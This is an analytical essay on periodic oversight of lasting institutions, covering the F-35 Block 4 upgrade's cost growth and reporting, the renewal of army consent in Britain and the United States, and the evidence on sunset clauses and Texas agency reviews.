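GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016) had warned about this arrangement. The auditors expected Block 4 to need nearly $3 billion over the next six years, enough to make it a major defense acquisition program in its own right. They recommended that the Pentagon hold a Milestone B review for Block 4, give it a separate baseline, and report regularly to Congress on its cost, schedule and performance.

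The F-22, an older stealth fighter, was a precedent. In 2003 the Air Force set up a program to modernize the plane, and managed and funded the work as a continuation of the original program. GAO found that the projected cost of the modernization and related reliability work had risen from $5.4 billion to $11.7 billion, and that the full set of capabilities would arrive seven years late. When GAO tried to compare the F-22 with older aircraft, it had trouble establishing what any of the upgrades had cost. All the programs had initially treated modernization as part of the original program, so neither the budget documents nor the reports to Congress clearly identified the spending on it. The Air Force eventually managed F-22 upgrades separately.

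The Pentagon refused to do the same for the F-35. Its formal reason, according to GAO, was that Block 4 continued the existing program. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the F-35 office, gave more practical reasons at a House hearing in March 2016 (Defense Daily, *Bogdan*). He said a separate program would need a new acquisition strategy, contracting strategy and threat report, and would have to go through the approval process again. This would cost more, require more staff and delay the start by six months to a year.

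Bogdan also argued that the separation was unnecessary. The office would give Block 4 its own contract and track its cost, schedule and performance independently. The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer would put it through an equivalent of Milestone B without using the name, which Bogdan said came with "all sorts of baggage". He acknowledged fears that the department was hiding a $3 billion upgrade inside a $50 billion development program, where nobody could see its costs change, and promised this would not happen.

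The program office had a reasonable case for keeping Block 4 within the F-35 program. Block 4 shares test aircraft, engineers and a production line with the rest of the F-35, so any division of costs is partly artificial, and a year is a long time to wait for a fighter upgrade. But the "baggage" the office wanted to avoid included the breach rule.

Congress compromised in the defense act for 2017, which barred the Pentagon from awarding Block 4 development contracts until it had submitted a report with the basic elements of a baseline. The Pentagon also had to update the report every year. Legislators would get much of the information in a baseline, but cost growth in Block 4 would still not force anyone to act.

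### How a large baseline dilutes a cost overrun

In 2018 the F-35 program office expected the Block 4 upgrade to cost $10.6 billion. By 2021 its estimate had risen 55% to $16.5 billion. In May 2023 GAO pointed out that an increase this large would have been a critical breach if Block 4 had been a separate program, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35's Block 4 upgrade 55 percent over target costs*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Block 4 Costs Keep Going Up* reports GAO's explanation that no breach occurred because the increase is a much smaller percentage of the whole F-35 program's cost.

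Suppose the cost of a $10 billion upgrade grows by 55%, to $15.5 billion. Inside a $400 billion program, the extra $5.5 billion raises the total by less than 1.4%. As a separate program, the upgrade would be in critical breach once it ran 25%, or $2.5 billion, over budget. Inside the larger program, it would have to run $100 billion over, ten times its original budget, to cause a critical breach if everything else stayed on budget.

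A separate program would probably have breached the critical cost threshold before 2021. That threshold is $13.25 billion on a baseline of $10.6 billion, and an earlier estimate, which GAO reported in April 2022, was already $15.1 billion. The comparison is not exact, because the published figures include inflation and the breach rule uses constant dollars, but inflation is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

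GAO could see how much costs had grown, but not why. Program officials mostly blamed added capabilities, which had raised the total from 66 to 80. GAO could not confirm this because the program's reports did not separate the cost of the additions from overruns on the original 66. Bogdan's promise had therefore held only in part, since members of Congress could see the growth in Block 4 but could not tell whether they were paying for a larger upgrade or for poor management.

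Block 4 would probably have survived a breach, as most programs do, but the Pentagon would have had to find the root cause and restructure the work in about 2021 or 2022. Instead, the program office decided in 2023 to reevaluate which capabilities it could realistically deliver, and two years later it still had no approved list.

### The Block 4 subprogram

In December 2023 Congress ordered the Pentagon to manage Block 4 as a "major subprogram" of the F-35 program, with its own measures of cost, schedule and performance. The Pentagon issued the necessary directive in March 2024, nearly eight years after GAO's recommendation. It planned to finish the founding documents in the fall of 2025.

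By then the plan had changed a great deal.

| Plan as of | Capabilities | Completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 66 | 2026 | $10.6 billion |
| 2023 | 80 | 2029 | $16.5 billion |
| 2025 | A reduced set, not yet approved | 2031 at the earliest | Unknown |

Program officials told GAO that the reduced Block 4 would not meet the intent of the original effort. They planned to drop some capabilities the military no longer needed and postpone others, including those that depend on a better engine, to later modernization efforts not yet defined. An upgrade can lose its endpoint this way, because the office can declare Block 4 complete in 2031 and move straight on to the postponed work. The Pentagon expects to fly the F-35 into the 2080s.

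The new baseline will let Congress measure future growth, but only from the new estimate and the shorter list of capabilities. If Block 4 then meets its targets, the program could report success even though the upgrade would cost more, do less and arrive at least five years later than planned in 2018.

The fall 2025 date slipped, and in February 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that it planned to include better development practices in the Block 4 acquisition plan by June. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026), Masiello, who now runs the F-35 office, told a Senate subcommittee that month that the office would deliver 55 Block 4 capabilities. The statement does not mention a subprogram baseline. According to the hearing transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), Masiello said that the program had fielded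 22 of the original requirements and noted that nobody in his position had appeared before the committee since 2016. The public part of the hearing lasted 38 minutes.

In August 2026 the Pentagon released a new estimate of about $536 billion for developing and buying the F-35, up $51 billion from the 2023 figure. Officials attributed about $900 million of the increase, less than 2%, to Block 4, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Public accounts of the estimate do not make clear whether the Block 4 subprogram has an approved baseline.

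GAO's next annual report on the program, dated June 25, 2026, might have settled the question, but the Pentagon decided that it contained "controlled unclassified information" and blocked its release. South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026) reports that this had not happened since Congress mandated annual F-35 reviews in 2005. The four defense committees received the report, but the public has only the title. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reports that GAO's spokesperson said in July that there was no plan to release it, and that the British government, a partner in the program, said in September that it had not seen it. The committees can still act on GAO's findings, but other legislators and the public cannot judge whether they should.

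### Oversight for software that is never finished

Block 4 is partly a software effort, and software rarely has a natural endpoint. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technologists and executives that advised the Secretary of Defense, made this argument in *Software Is Never Done*, a 2019 study that Congress had requested. Pentagon rules divide a weapon's life into development, production and sustainment, and fund each stage separately. That sequence suits a ship, but programmers do much the same work before and after the first release, writing features, fixing faults and closing security holes. Software also becomes less useful and less safe if nobody updates it, because the systems around it change and attackers find new weaknesses.

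The board concluded that the Pentagon should keep funding and improving software for as long as people used it. It proposed funding each program from a single budget category for its whole life, and wanted managers to judge programs mainly by how quickly working code reached users. In effect, the board was asking the Pentagon to oversee software as a standing program from the beginning, rather than as a bounded project.

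In the defense act for 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a new route for acquiring software, and the Pentagon issued full rules for its "software acquisition pathway" in October 2020. The pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, the military sponsor writes a short statement of what users need, and the users' organization agrees to make people available for the work. The program prepares a cost estimate, a strategy and a road map. A senior official then decides whether the program may enter the execution phase.

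During execution, the team builds a minimum viable product, then uses feedback from users to develop the first version good enough for operational use. The program must show that its software works in operational use within a year of first spending money on it, and then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. The sponsor and users also conduct a value assessment at least annually to judge whether the improvements justify the program's past and future costs. The responsible official uses the result to help decide what happens next.

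Programs on the pathway, however large, do not count as major defense acquisition programs unless a senior official decides otherwise, so the Nunn-McCurdy rule does not apply to them. This makes sense for work whose requirements are supposed to change, but it makes the value assessment the main way to catch programs that are no longer worth the money. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for the software in weapons and business systems.

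GAO's findings about its use are not very encouraging. In 2025, officials told GAO that the Block 4 subprogram would probably combine the software pathway with the traditional process for large weapons, which would let them tailor their reporting and documentation. They planned to manage a second subprogram, for the F-35's engine and cooling system, under a policy that the Pentagon had already canceled. GAO objected that this would leave no current guidance to ensure active oversight. The Pentagon has since agreed to choose a current pathway, but no earlier than 2027.

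Plans for frequent releases do not guarantee progress. For Block 4, the F-35 office loosely followed agile methods and planned to deliver small groups of capabilities as they became ready. By 2023, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, it had struggled for three years to deliver them on time. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes one software version that the program expected to finish in three iterations and release in March 2023. By the fall of 2025, that version had needed at least 13 iterations and still had no release date. In fiscal year 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

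Masiello wants to fix this by replacing "event-driven" releases, which wait for a capability to be ready, with releases on a predictable schedule. That may well get working features to pilots sooner. It would also make Block 4 more like a standing program, because each release would go out on its date with whatever was ready. An overseer would then have to look at a release's contents to learn whether the work was progressing.

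### Whether a value assessment can stop a program

Value assessments have one advantage over baselines, because a program can meet its cost and schedule targets and still produce software that nobody wants, and users are the people most likely to notice. Stopping a software project should also waste less money than stopping a hardware project, because users can often keep the last working version, whereas a half-built missile silo is useless.

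But the sponsor and users are poorly placed to stop a program. The sponsor asked for the software, and the users will usually prefer a disappointing tool that might improve to no tool at all. If the program were cancelled, they might not get to spend the savings on something else. Their assessment goes to an official in the same department, who isn't required to tell Congress or stop work, whatever the assessment finds. If nobody acts, the team keeps working on new releases until the money runs out.

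The Pentagon could strengthen the assessment by having money for the next period lapse by default unless the official finds in writing that the last period was worth the cost. It would also help if the people making that judgment could spend the money elsewhere. Even then, a threat to withhold the money has to be credible, and users who depend on one supplier may not be able to go without it for long.

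The F-35 shows how difficult that is. The computer upgrade that supports Block 4, Technology Refresh 3, performed so badly in testing that the program delayed delivery of new aircraft and put them into storage. The delay was a stronger sign of customer dissatisfaction than most value assessments are likely to give. The military services then agreed to accept the aircraft with cut-down software, in which the program had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025 Lockheed had delivered 158 aircraft with the new hardware, according to DOT&E, and none of those that went to the US services was ready for combat. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the upgrade was still awaiting certification for combat, and that the services could use the jets they had received over the previous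 two years only for training.

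## Standing armies and renewable consent

Britain and the United States cannot do without an army, but their legislatures have granted permission for one only for short periods at a time, Britain's since 1689 and America's since 1789. Such short-term permission for a lasting institution is renewable consent. The president's annual consent to atomic weapons production was another form of it, though for armies the legislature gives the consent.

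Renewable consent and sunset clauses both use an expiry date, but for different purposes. Legislators who put a sunset clause on a new surveillance power usually doubt that the power should last, so they require its supporters to make their case again. Hardly any legislators voting on the renewal of an army want to disband it. Because their consent expires, the government must return to the legislature, where they debate the terms on which the army continues.

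Renewable consent also differs from an ordinary annual budget, which supplies money under laws that stay in force without it. If the British Parliament failed to renew its consent, soldiers could still draw their pay, but their commanders would lose the legal power to punish them for disobedience. The American arrangement is closer to a budget. The Constitution limits how long money for the army can last, but the laws that organize and discipline the army are permanent. When Congress misses its deadline for annual funding, soldiers are therefore still under military law and have to report for duty, possibly unpaid.

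### From the Mutiny Acts to five-year renewals

King James II built a large peacetime army without Parliament's approval, and lost his throne in 1688. The Bill of Rights, which Parliament passed the next year, made it illegal to raise or keep an army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. It did not specify how Parliament should give that consent or for how long.

The Mutiny Act of 1689 filled the gap almost by accident. A regiment loyal to James had mutinied at Ipswich, and officers had little legal power to punish soldiers in peacetime. Parliament gave them that power through courts martial, but only for about seven months. It then renewed the act, usually for a year at a time.

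Early Parliaments were quite willing to refuse consent. After a war with France ended in 1697, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made William III send his Dutch guards home. It also let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and did not pass another for several years. The army continued without the Act, though with weaker discipline. It shrank because Parliament cut its numbers and funding, which suggests that the Mutiny Act was never Parliament's strongest control over the army.

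Parliament passed Mutiny Acts every year until 1879. It then wrote a lasting code of military law, but still passed a short act every year to keep the code in force. Since 1955 it has passed a full act about every five years and used a simpler form of renewal in the years between.

The Armed Forces Act 2006 is the current code for all three services. Between full renewals, ministers extend it by up to a year at a time with a continuation order, which both Houses must approve in draft. The debates are short, and members can accept or reject an order but not amend it. They can therefore change the code only through the renewal act, which comes every five years. Parliament last passed one in December 2021, and it allowed continuation orders to extend the code until the end of 2026 at the latest.

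If the code lapsed, commanding officers and courts martial could no longer enforce the duty to obey lawful commands or punish desertion, although civilian courts could still try a soldier for theft or murder. The soldiers would still be in the army and owe allegiance to the king. Britain could still pay its army but could not reliably command it, and no government or opposition is likely to risk that to win an argument.

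### The 2026 renewal

The government introduced the latest renewal bill in January 2026. The government's guide, *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, describes renewing the 2006 act as the bill's main purpose. The bill would also create a Defence Housing Service, change how military courts treat victims, raise the maximum age at which the military can recall reservists, and let defense personnel stop drones near their bases.

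The House of Commons passed the bill on June 22, and the House of Lords passed an amended version on October 27. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the bill went back to the Lords on December 1. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), the official list of the bill's documents, showed no act on December 5, which indicates that the bill had not yet become law. The existing consent was due to run out in less than four weeks. A late finish is not unusual, since the 2021 act received royal assent on December 15.

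### Two years in the American Constitution

Americans who had lived alongside British troops did not want a permanent army of their own, but they disagreed about how to prevent one. *The Army Clause, Part 2* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces the argument through the Constitutional Convention of 1787. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed capping the peacetime army, perhaps at two or three thousand men. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey replied that countries generally prepare for war in peacetime, so some standing force might be unavoidable. The delegates rejected the cap and turned to limiting the army's funding.

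Charles Pinckney of South Carolina suggested limiting army funding grants to one year, as in Britain. A committee raised the limit to two years, and Gerry said he could not think of a reason for the longer term. Roger Sherman of Connecticut answered that House members would face election every two years and that Congress might not be in session when an annual grant ran out. The final text lets Congress "raise and support Armies" but limits any appropriation for that use to two years.

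The delegates put no such limit on the navy. James Madison explained why in *Federalist, no. 41* (1788), one of the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support for the Constitution. He argued that a government could not turn warships against its own people's liberties as it could soldiers. To critics who preferred Britain's annual vote, Madison replied that Parliament chose to vote money for a year at a time, but nothing stopped it from voting money for ten. Congress could vote army money for longer than a year, but only up to a maximum fixed by the Constitution.

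### Hamilton's case for a regular vote

Hamilton made the fullest defense of the two-year limit in essays 24 to 26 of *The Federalist*. In the first two, he argues against the obvious alternative, a ban on peacetime armies. The United States had a long frontier to guard, with British and Spanish posts nearby, and he thought a ban would prevent it from preparing until an enemy had attacked. He also thought leaders who felt threatened would break the ban anyway, and each breach would make the next one easier. Pennsylvania had already raised troops in peacetime, despite the warning against standing armies in its own declaration of rights.

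Essay 26 explains why a regular vote would work better. Because the money expires, Congress has to decide at least every two years whether to keep an army, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". It cannot give the president a permanent fund instead, even if most members trust the president.

Hamilton then relied on party rivalry, a check that works even if nobody is public-spirited. Some members of Congress will always want to attack the majority, and military spending gives them a good subject for speeches. If the majority asks for too large an army, its opponents will tell the public, and so will state legislatures that are suspicious of federal power.

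The last premise is that an army big enough to threaten the whole country could grow only in steps, so a president and Congress who wanted one would have to keep up their conspiracy for years. Hamilton found this hard to believe, because new members would arrive after every election, and each would have to join the plot or keep quiet about it.

The premise about rivalry has held up best. The premise about time made sense when the army had fewer than a thousand men, but the United States has kept a large peacetime army since the 1940s. A president who wants to misuse it does not need years to build it, and can order troops into a city within days. A vote every two years limits a force's growth reasonably well but does little to control how a president uses a force that already exists. Renewable permission for AI developers would have the same problem if their systems changed faster than the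 permission came up for renewal.

### How the limit shrank

For over a century, Congress funded the whole army, including its guns and horses, for short terms. That practice lost its legal basis in 1904, according to *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, an April 2026 Just Security article that argues for reviving the limit. Solicitor General Henry Hoyt concluded in a three-page opinion that to "raise and support" an army did not include equipping it. On this reading, the limit covers little more than soldiers' pay and excludes weapons, vehicles, fuel and buildings.

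The article's case against Hoyt is fairly strong. He cited no dictionaries or statutes from the founding period, when "support" commonly meant to maintain or to supply with what is needed. The government can also sign a long contract and vote the money for it every two years, and federal grant programs still do something similar. This weakens the usual practical defense of his reading, which is that weapons take longer than two years to build.

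That would raise costs even if Congress never withheld the money, because suppliers who might not get paid in year three will charge more in year one. The article puts the extra cost at no more than about $20.3 billion a year, or 2.4% of defense spending, though this is a rough estimate by advocates of the change.

Hoyt's opinion came up again in 1941, during the debate on Lend-Lease, the program that supplied Britain and other allies with arms. The majority relied on it in its committee reports. Republicans called that reading unconstitutional in a separate report and won a floor amendment that put a two-year limit on the relevant powers. Just Security treats the amendment as a rebuke to Hoyt, but it may only have been a compromise, since members could vote for a time limit without accepting the constitutional argument. The Attorney General still relied on the opinion in 1948 to exempt the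 new Air Force.

Congress kept funding most of the military year by year, so the narrower reading had limited effect for decades. But longer terms became routine for some purposes. Money to buy army equipment now normally stays available for three years, and money for construction for five.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, went much further. It provided defense money that stays available until the end of September 2029. Just Security puts the amount at $156 billion and estimates that the share of military funding within the two-year limit fell from about 83% to 68%. These figures imply that about $120 billion out of roughly $710 billion already exceeded the limit before the law, so the new money more than doubled the excess. But the $156 billion includes money for warships, which the clause has never covered, so less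 than the full amount conflicts with the clause, even on a broad reading.

Four-year funding lets an activity continue by default. When funding expires, either chamber of Congress can stop an activity by refusing to renew it. But if the money is already available until 2029, stopping the activity before then takes a new law, which needs both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each to override a veto. The article gives the example of Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas where thousands of immigrants are detained. It reports that the law has funded the detention through September 2029. A House elected in 2026 to end that operation could not do so by withholding the money. It could still refuse to pass other spending until the president gave way, but that would affect much more than the detention operation.

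### Does a renewal that always passes restrain anyone?

Opponents of the Constitution quickly saw the weakness in Hamilton's argument. One of them, who wrote as "Federal Farmer", predicted that once Congress had raised an army, it would keep paying for it indefinitely. Some states asked for a rule requiring a supermajority to keep an army in peacetime, but did not get it. Federal Farmer was right on the central point. Congress has never used the two-year limit to abolish the army, and the British Parliament has not withheld its consent since the early 1700s, so the votes can look like a formality.

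The usual defense of renewal is that the government needs a bill by a certain date, and legislators can amend it. Ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons and can keep an awkward subject off the agenda for years, but they have to bring the armed forces before the House at least once every five years.

British critics of military practice have won changes this way. Opponents of flogging raised the issue during debates on the annual Mutiny Bill for decades, and in 1868 the Commons voted, against the government's wishes, to end it in peacetime. The committee that examined the 1991 bill recommended that military law stop treating gay sex as a crime where civilian law did not. The government accepted the recommendation the following year, although the forces went on dismissing gay personnel until 2000. In 2006, after a long campaign by relatives, the government used the renewal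 bill to pardon more than 300 soldiers executed for desertion and similar offenses in the First World War.

Critics who lose at one renewal can also prepare for the next. The armed forces covenant is a promise that people who serve should not be worse off for it. The 2021 act required local councils and some other public bodies to take account of it. The Lords voted to extend the duty to central government, but the Commons refused. The 2026 bill extends it to the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put the covenant fully into law, so the renewal was not the only reason for the change, but it provided a bill and a date for making it.

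Housing may become the next example of a change won through a renewal, but the Armed Forces Bill is not yet law. In October 2026 the Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 and added a "military homes standard" for single personnel's accommodation, as Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports. In a government report, 39% of personnel had said that living in this accommodation made them want to leave the forces. A government with a majority in the Commons can reverse such defeats. On November 24 the Commons rejected one Lords amendment, identified only as number 2, by 299 votes to 87, and all but one of the 299 were Labour members, according to Ayes and Noes' *Armed Forces Bill Lords Amendment 2* (2026).

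Nearly all of these British changes concern how the forces treat their own people. None limited the size of the army or where a government could send it, probably because a threat to let military discipline collapse is believable enough to win a clause about housing but not to stop a war.

American legislators have won more by withholding money, which they can do partially and for a few months. In early 1877 House Democrats objected to President Ulysses Grant's use of troops to prop up Republican governments in the South. They refused to pass an army funding bill without restrictions, the Republican Senate would not accept any, and Congress adjourned without passing a bill. From July until November the army had no money for pay, and some officers borrowed from bankers. The soldiers stayed on duty, but the next year's funding act included what is now called the Posse Comitatus Act, which is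 still in force and makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it.

A similar fight helped end American bombing in Cambodia. In June 1973 Congress attached a ban to a spending bill, and President Richard Nixon vetoed it. With government funding due to expire at the end of the month, Nixon agreed to stop the bombing by August 15.

In both cases, which Hamilton would have recognized, an opposition used a funding deadline to limit what a president could do with soldiers, and won without abolishing anything. The deadlines worked because the president needed the money soon and had no other source. Four-year funding and the freedom to redirect money weaken both conditions. When annual funding lapsed in October 2025, the Trump administration paid troops with unspent research money.

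A renewal can loosen oversight as well as tighten it. The Commons also votes each year on the maximum size of the forces, a procedure known as Votes A. The 2026 bill, whose main purpose is to renew Parliament's consent to the armed forces, would remove the Votes A reporting requirements for the reserves.

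## Sunset clauses and the survival of agencies

A sunset clause ends an agency, a rule or a grant of power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The effect of expiry depends on which of these the clause covers.

When an agency lapses, its staff lose their employer, but the laws it enforced usually stay in force, so another body has to enforce them. When a rule lapses, the agency carries on, but the people the rule covered no longer have to comply with it. When a power lapses, officials keep their jobs but can no longer use it. Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Bill Clinton. The Justice Department went on prosecuting crimes, but judges could no longer appoint new counsels under that law.

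An expiry date can tighten control or loosen it. It restrains the government when attached to a surveillance power, but helps the regulated companies when attached to a safety rule, including a rule for AI developers.

A periodic review does not end an agency on its own, so the agency continues if the legislature ignores a recommendation to abolish it. A law can provide for a review, an expiry date or both. Congress has put expiry dates on many laws without providing for a formal review, and Texas reviews some bodies, such as its river authorities, that have no expiry date.

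### The case for laws that expire

Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this default matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. Time limits on American army funding also change only the default, and they matter for the same reason.

In the first Congress, in 1789, James Madison wanted an expiry date in the Impost Act, which taxed imports. Other members saw no need for one, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal, and Congress adopted Madison's clause. Representative Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina thought nearly every law should have an expiry date.

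A more recent example is the federal ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years. Supporters tried to make it permanent and failed, so it lapsed in 2004. To end the ban, opponents only had to block its renewal rather than pass a repeal.

Gersen's other main argument is that temporary laws let legislators use better information. Legislators who pass a law usually have to guess at its effects, while those who vote on its renewal five years later can look at what happened. An expiry date also limits the harm from a mistake, so a legislature can more easily try something it is unsure about. Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful for newly recognized risks, when the public is frightened and the evidence is thin, and would make them the normal choice in such cases. Gersen's case study is the American laws that followed the September 11 attacks.

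Gersen does not think renewal automatically improves a law. Legislators may pass a bad law more readily if it is temporary, and may look at it less carefully when it comes up for renewal. A series of easy renewals could then keep in force a law that would have failed if proposed as permanent.

### Kysar's objections

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, takes the opposite view and recommends a presumption against temporary laws. Kysar starts from the premise that Congress writes and enforces its own procedural rules, so it can get around any of them when political pressure is strong enough. A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators think carefully, but nothing outside Congress can force them to.

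Kysar doubts that legislators learn much from a renewal. They must choose the scope and length of the sunset clause at the start, when they know least, so they cannot tell which parts of a law will need another look, or when. Even if good evidence turns up, interest groups may stop them from using it.

Expiry dates also give those groups more reason to lobby. A company with a permanent tax break can stop lobbying for it. If the break expires every two years, the company has to keep asking Congress to renew it, and legislators can request something in return, such as campaign contributions. People who rely on the law also can't plan on it lasting past its next expiry date.

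Kysar's most concrete objection is about budgets. Official cost estimates cover a fixed period, often ten years. A tax cut that costs $100 billion a year appears as $1 trillion over ten years, but as only $500 billion if the law says the cut will end after five. If Congress intends to renew the cut anyway, the estimate omits half of the cost. The lower figure also helps the bill get past rules that require Congress to pay for tax cuts. Congressional lists of expiring tax provisions had 18 entries in 1990 and 15 in 1991. The list that Congress's tax staff published in 2010 had 251.

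The tax law of 2017 fits this pattern. Its official cost was $1.5 trillion over ten years. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites estimates that it would have been $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. Critics said at the time that a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. In July 2025, Congress made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent.

Sunset clauses suit tax cuts poorly because the people who write the expiry date often don't intend the cuts to end. Kysar accepts that the objections to temporary laws are weaker for emergencies and experiments, the cases where Gersen most wants such laws, so the two are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about whether legislators will use what they learn. An expiry date forces a decision but doesn't produce evidence, so someone must be assigned to collect it before the vote.

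### Do expiry dates win votes?

Legislators also add sunset clauses to help get bills passed. Opponents may accept a law if they know they will get another chance to defeat it. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel, whose work Underhill and Ayres discuss, examined a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 31% had some kind of time limit. Of those, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. The raw gap probably exaggerates the effect, because bills that renew existing programs often have time limits and would tend to pass anyway. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60% on average.

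Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment to test whether a sunset clause changes people's minds about a proposed law. In the fall of 2019, they recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each one a single proposal. It dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, and took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. For overdoses, the liberal law would have opened places where people could use drugs legally with medical help nearby, the neutral law would have trained police officers and paramedics, and the conservative law would have raised penalties for possession.

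The researchers also varied whether and how the law would expire. Some participants read about a law with no expiry date, some about a law that would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, and others about a law with a conditional sunset, which would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. The two topics, three approaches and three expiry rules made 18 groups of about 91 people each. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

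Neither kind of sunset clause increased support overall. The picture changed when the researchers looked at liberals and conservatives separately.

| Participants and law | No sunset | Five-year sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

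Liberal participants became more willing to accept a conservative law if it had an expiry date, but conservative participants did not show the same shift toward liberal laws. If legislators behave like the participants, sunset clauses will help conservative bills more than liberal ones.

The finding is tentative. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, so they chose a sample size for testing the whole group, not liberals and conservatives separately. Only about 60 conservatives rated each version of the liberal laws. Liberals also considered both topics more important than conservatives did, so a test about border security might give a different result. Even with a sunset clause, liberals' average support for the conservative laws stayed below the middle of the scale, which means many still opposed them.

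Participants who read about either kind of sunset clause also thought Congress was less likely to keep a failed law. American states have tested that belief on their own agencies since the 1970s.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. These laws gave agencies expiry dates and provided for a review of each agency before its date. Texas's program, which began in 1977, is one of the longest-running.

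A Texas agency usually comes up for review every 12 years. More than a year before the legislature meets to decide its future, the agency writes a self-evaluation report on its work, its problems and why the state still needs it. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then spend months checking the report. They interview employees and people who deal with the agency, and publish recommendations to keep, change, merge or abolish it.

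Next, the commission holds a public hearing and votes on the recommendations. It has five senators, five members of the state House and two members of the public, so most of the people who hear the evidence will also vote on the resulting bill. A legislator then introduces the bill, which continues the agency with the recommended changes. It must pass both chambers, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency normally has a year to wind up its affairs.

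This procedure answers part of Kysar's objection about information, because professional staff collect evidence before each vote. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, about 80% of the recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. Most of these are repairs, such as better contracting, a different board or fewer kinds of license.

Texas has carried out 603 sunset reviews since 1977. After these reviews, it abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 while transferring or consolidating their work (about 9%). Texas has reviewed many agencies more than once, so the share of agencies that eventually ended must be higher.

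The Texas Lottery Commission shows that an agency can end while its work continues. Reviewers found that the commissioners had been too passive and had no clear vision for the agency. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass a bill to continue the agency, so it ended. But another law moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's licensing department, and ordered a further review of the lottery in 2028–29.

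The Texas Sunset Commission says its reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has given it. The latest round is a reason to treat such figures with some caution. The commission expects net savings of about $135 million over five years, but that includes more than $147 million from getting prisoners into rehabilitation programs sooner, which depends on how well the prison system carries out the change. Without those savings, the round would cost the state money.

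An expiry date can also endanger an agency that nobody wants to abolish. The Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, needed an extension in 2017, but the regular legislative session ended without one. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controlled the Senate's agenda, had used the extension as leverage to get a special session on matters unrelated to doctors, including a bill about which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, the board got its extension, and the bathroom bill failed. Critics of the British army have also used renewal bills as leverage, but to win better treatment for soldiers, which is an army matter.

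### What the state programs achieved

States abolished about 13% of the agencies they reviewed under sunset laws between 1976 and 1989. This disappointed reformers who had expected the laws to eliminate a large part of state government, although some of the surviving agencies changed.

Many states gave up on sunset reviews. Underhill and Ayres quote Richard Kearney's finding, from a survey at the end of the 1980s, that twelve states had stopped their reviews. The reasons included the cost and time involved, heavy lobbying by affected groups, little public interest, and the small number of terminations. South Carolina dropped its program in the 1990s, probably for similar reasons. States have to pay for reviews every year, and legislators will find it hard to justify the cost if agencies almost always survive.

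Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt reached a much more favorable conclusion in a 2025 article, *An Iridescent Sunset*. Using data from 1963 to 2022, they compared the economies of American states that adopted sunset laws with those of states that had not. They also analyzed groups of adopting states separately and repeated the analysis without states that lacked a good match. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, Quandt reports that real economic output per person was about 27%, or $9,000, higher within ten years of adoption. The gains tended to taper off after about five years.

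Gains were most consistent from laws that put expiry dates on agencies. Jones and Quandt suggest that the first round of reviews eliminated a backlog of low-value agencies and programs, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. The evidence on expiry dates for rules is thinner because only four states had adopted them. Tennessee had the clearest gain of the four, at roughly $3,000 per person.

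An effect of 27% is hard to believe. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have had to more than double a state's growth rate, mainly by reviewing agencies that mostly survived. The Texas Sunset Commission's own figure for savings and revenue comes to about $35 per Texan over four decades. Sunset reviews can also help an economy in ways that do not appear in a state budget, for instance by making it easier to enter a trade, but those benefits would have to be far larger than the savings and revenue to produce a 27% effect.

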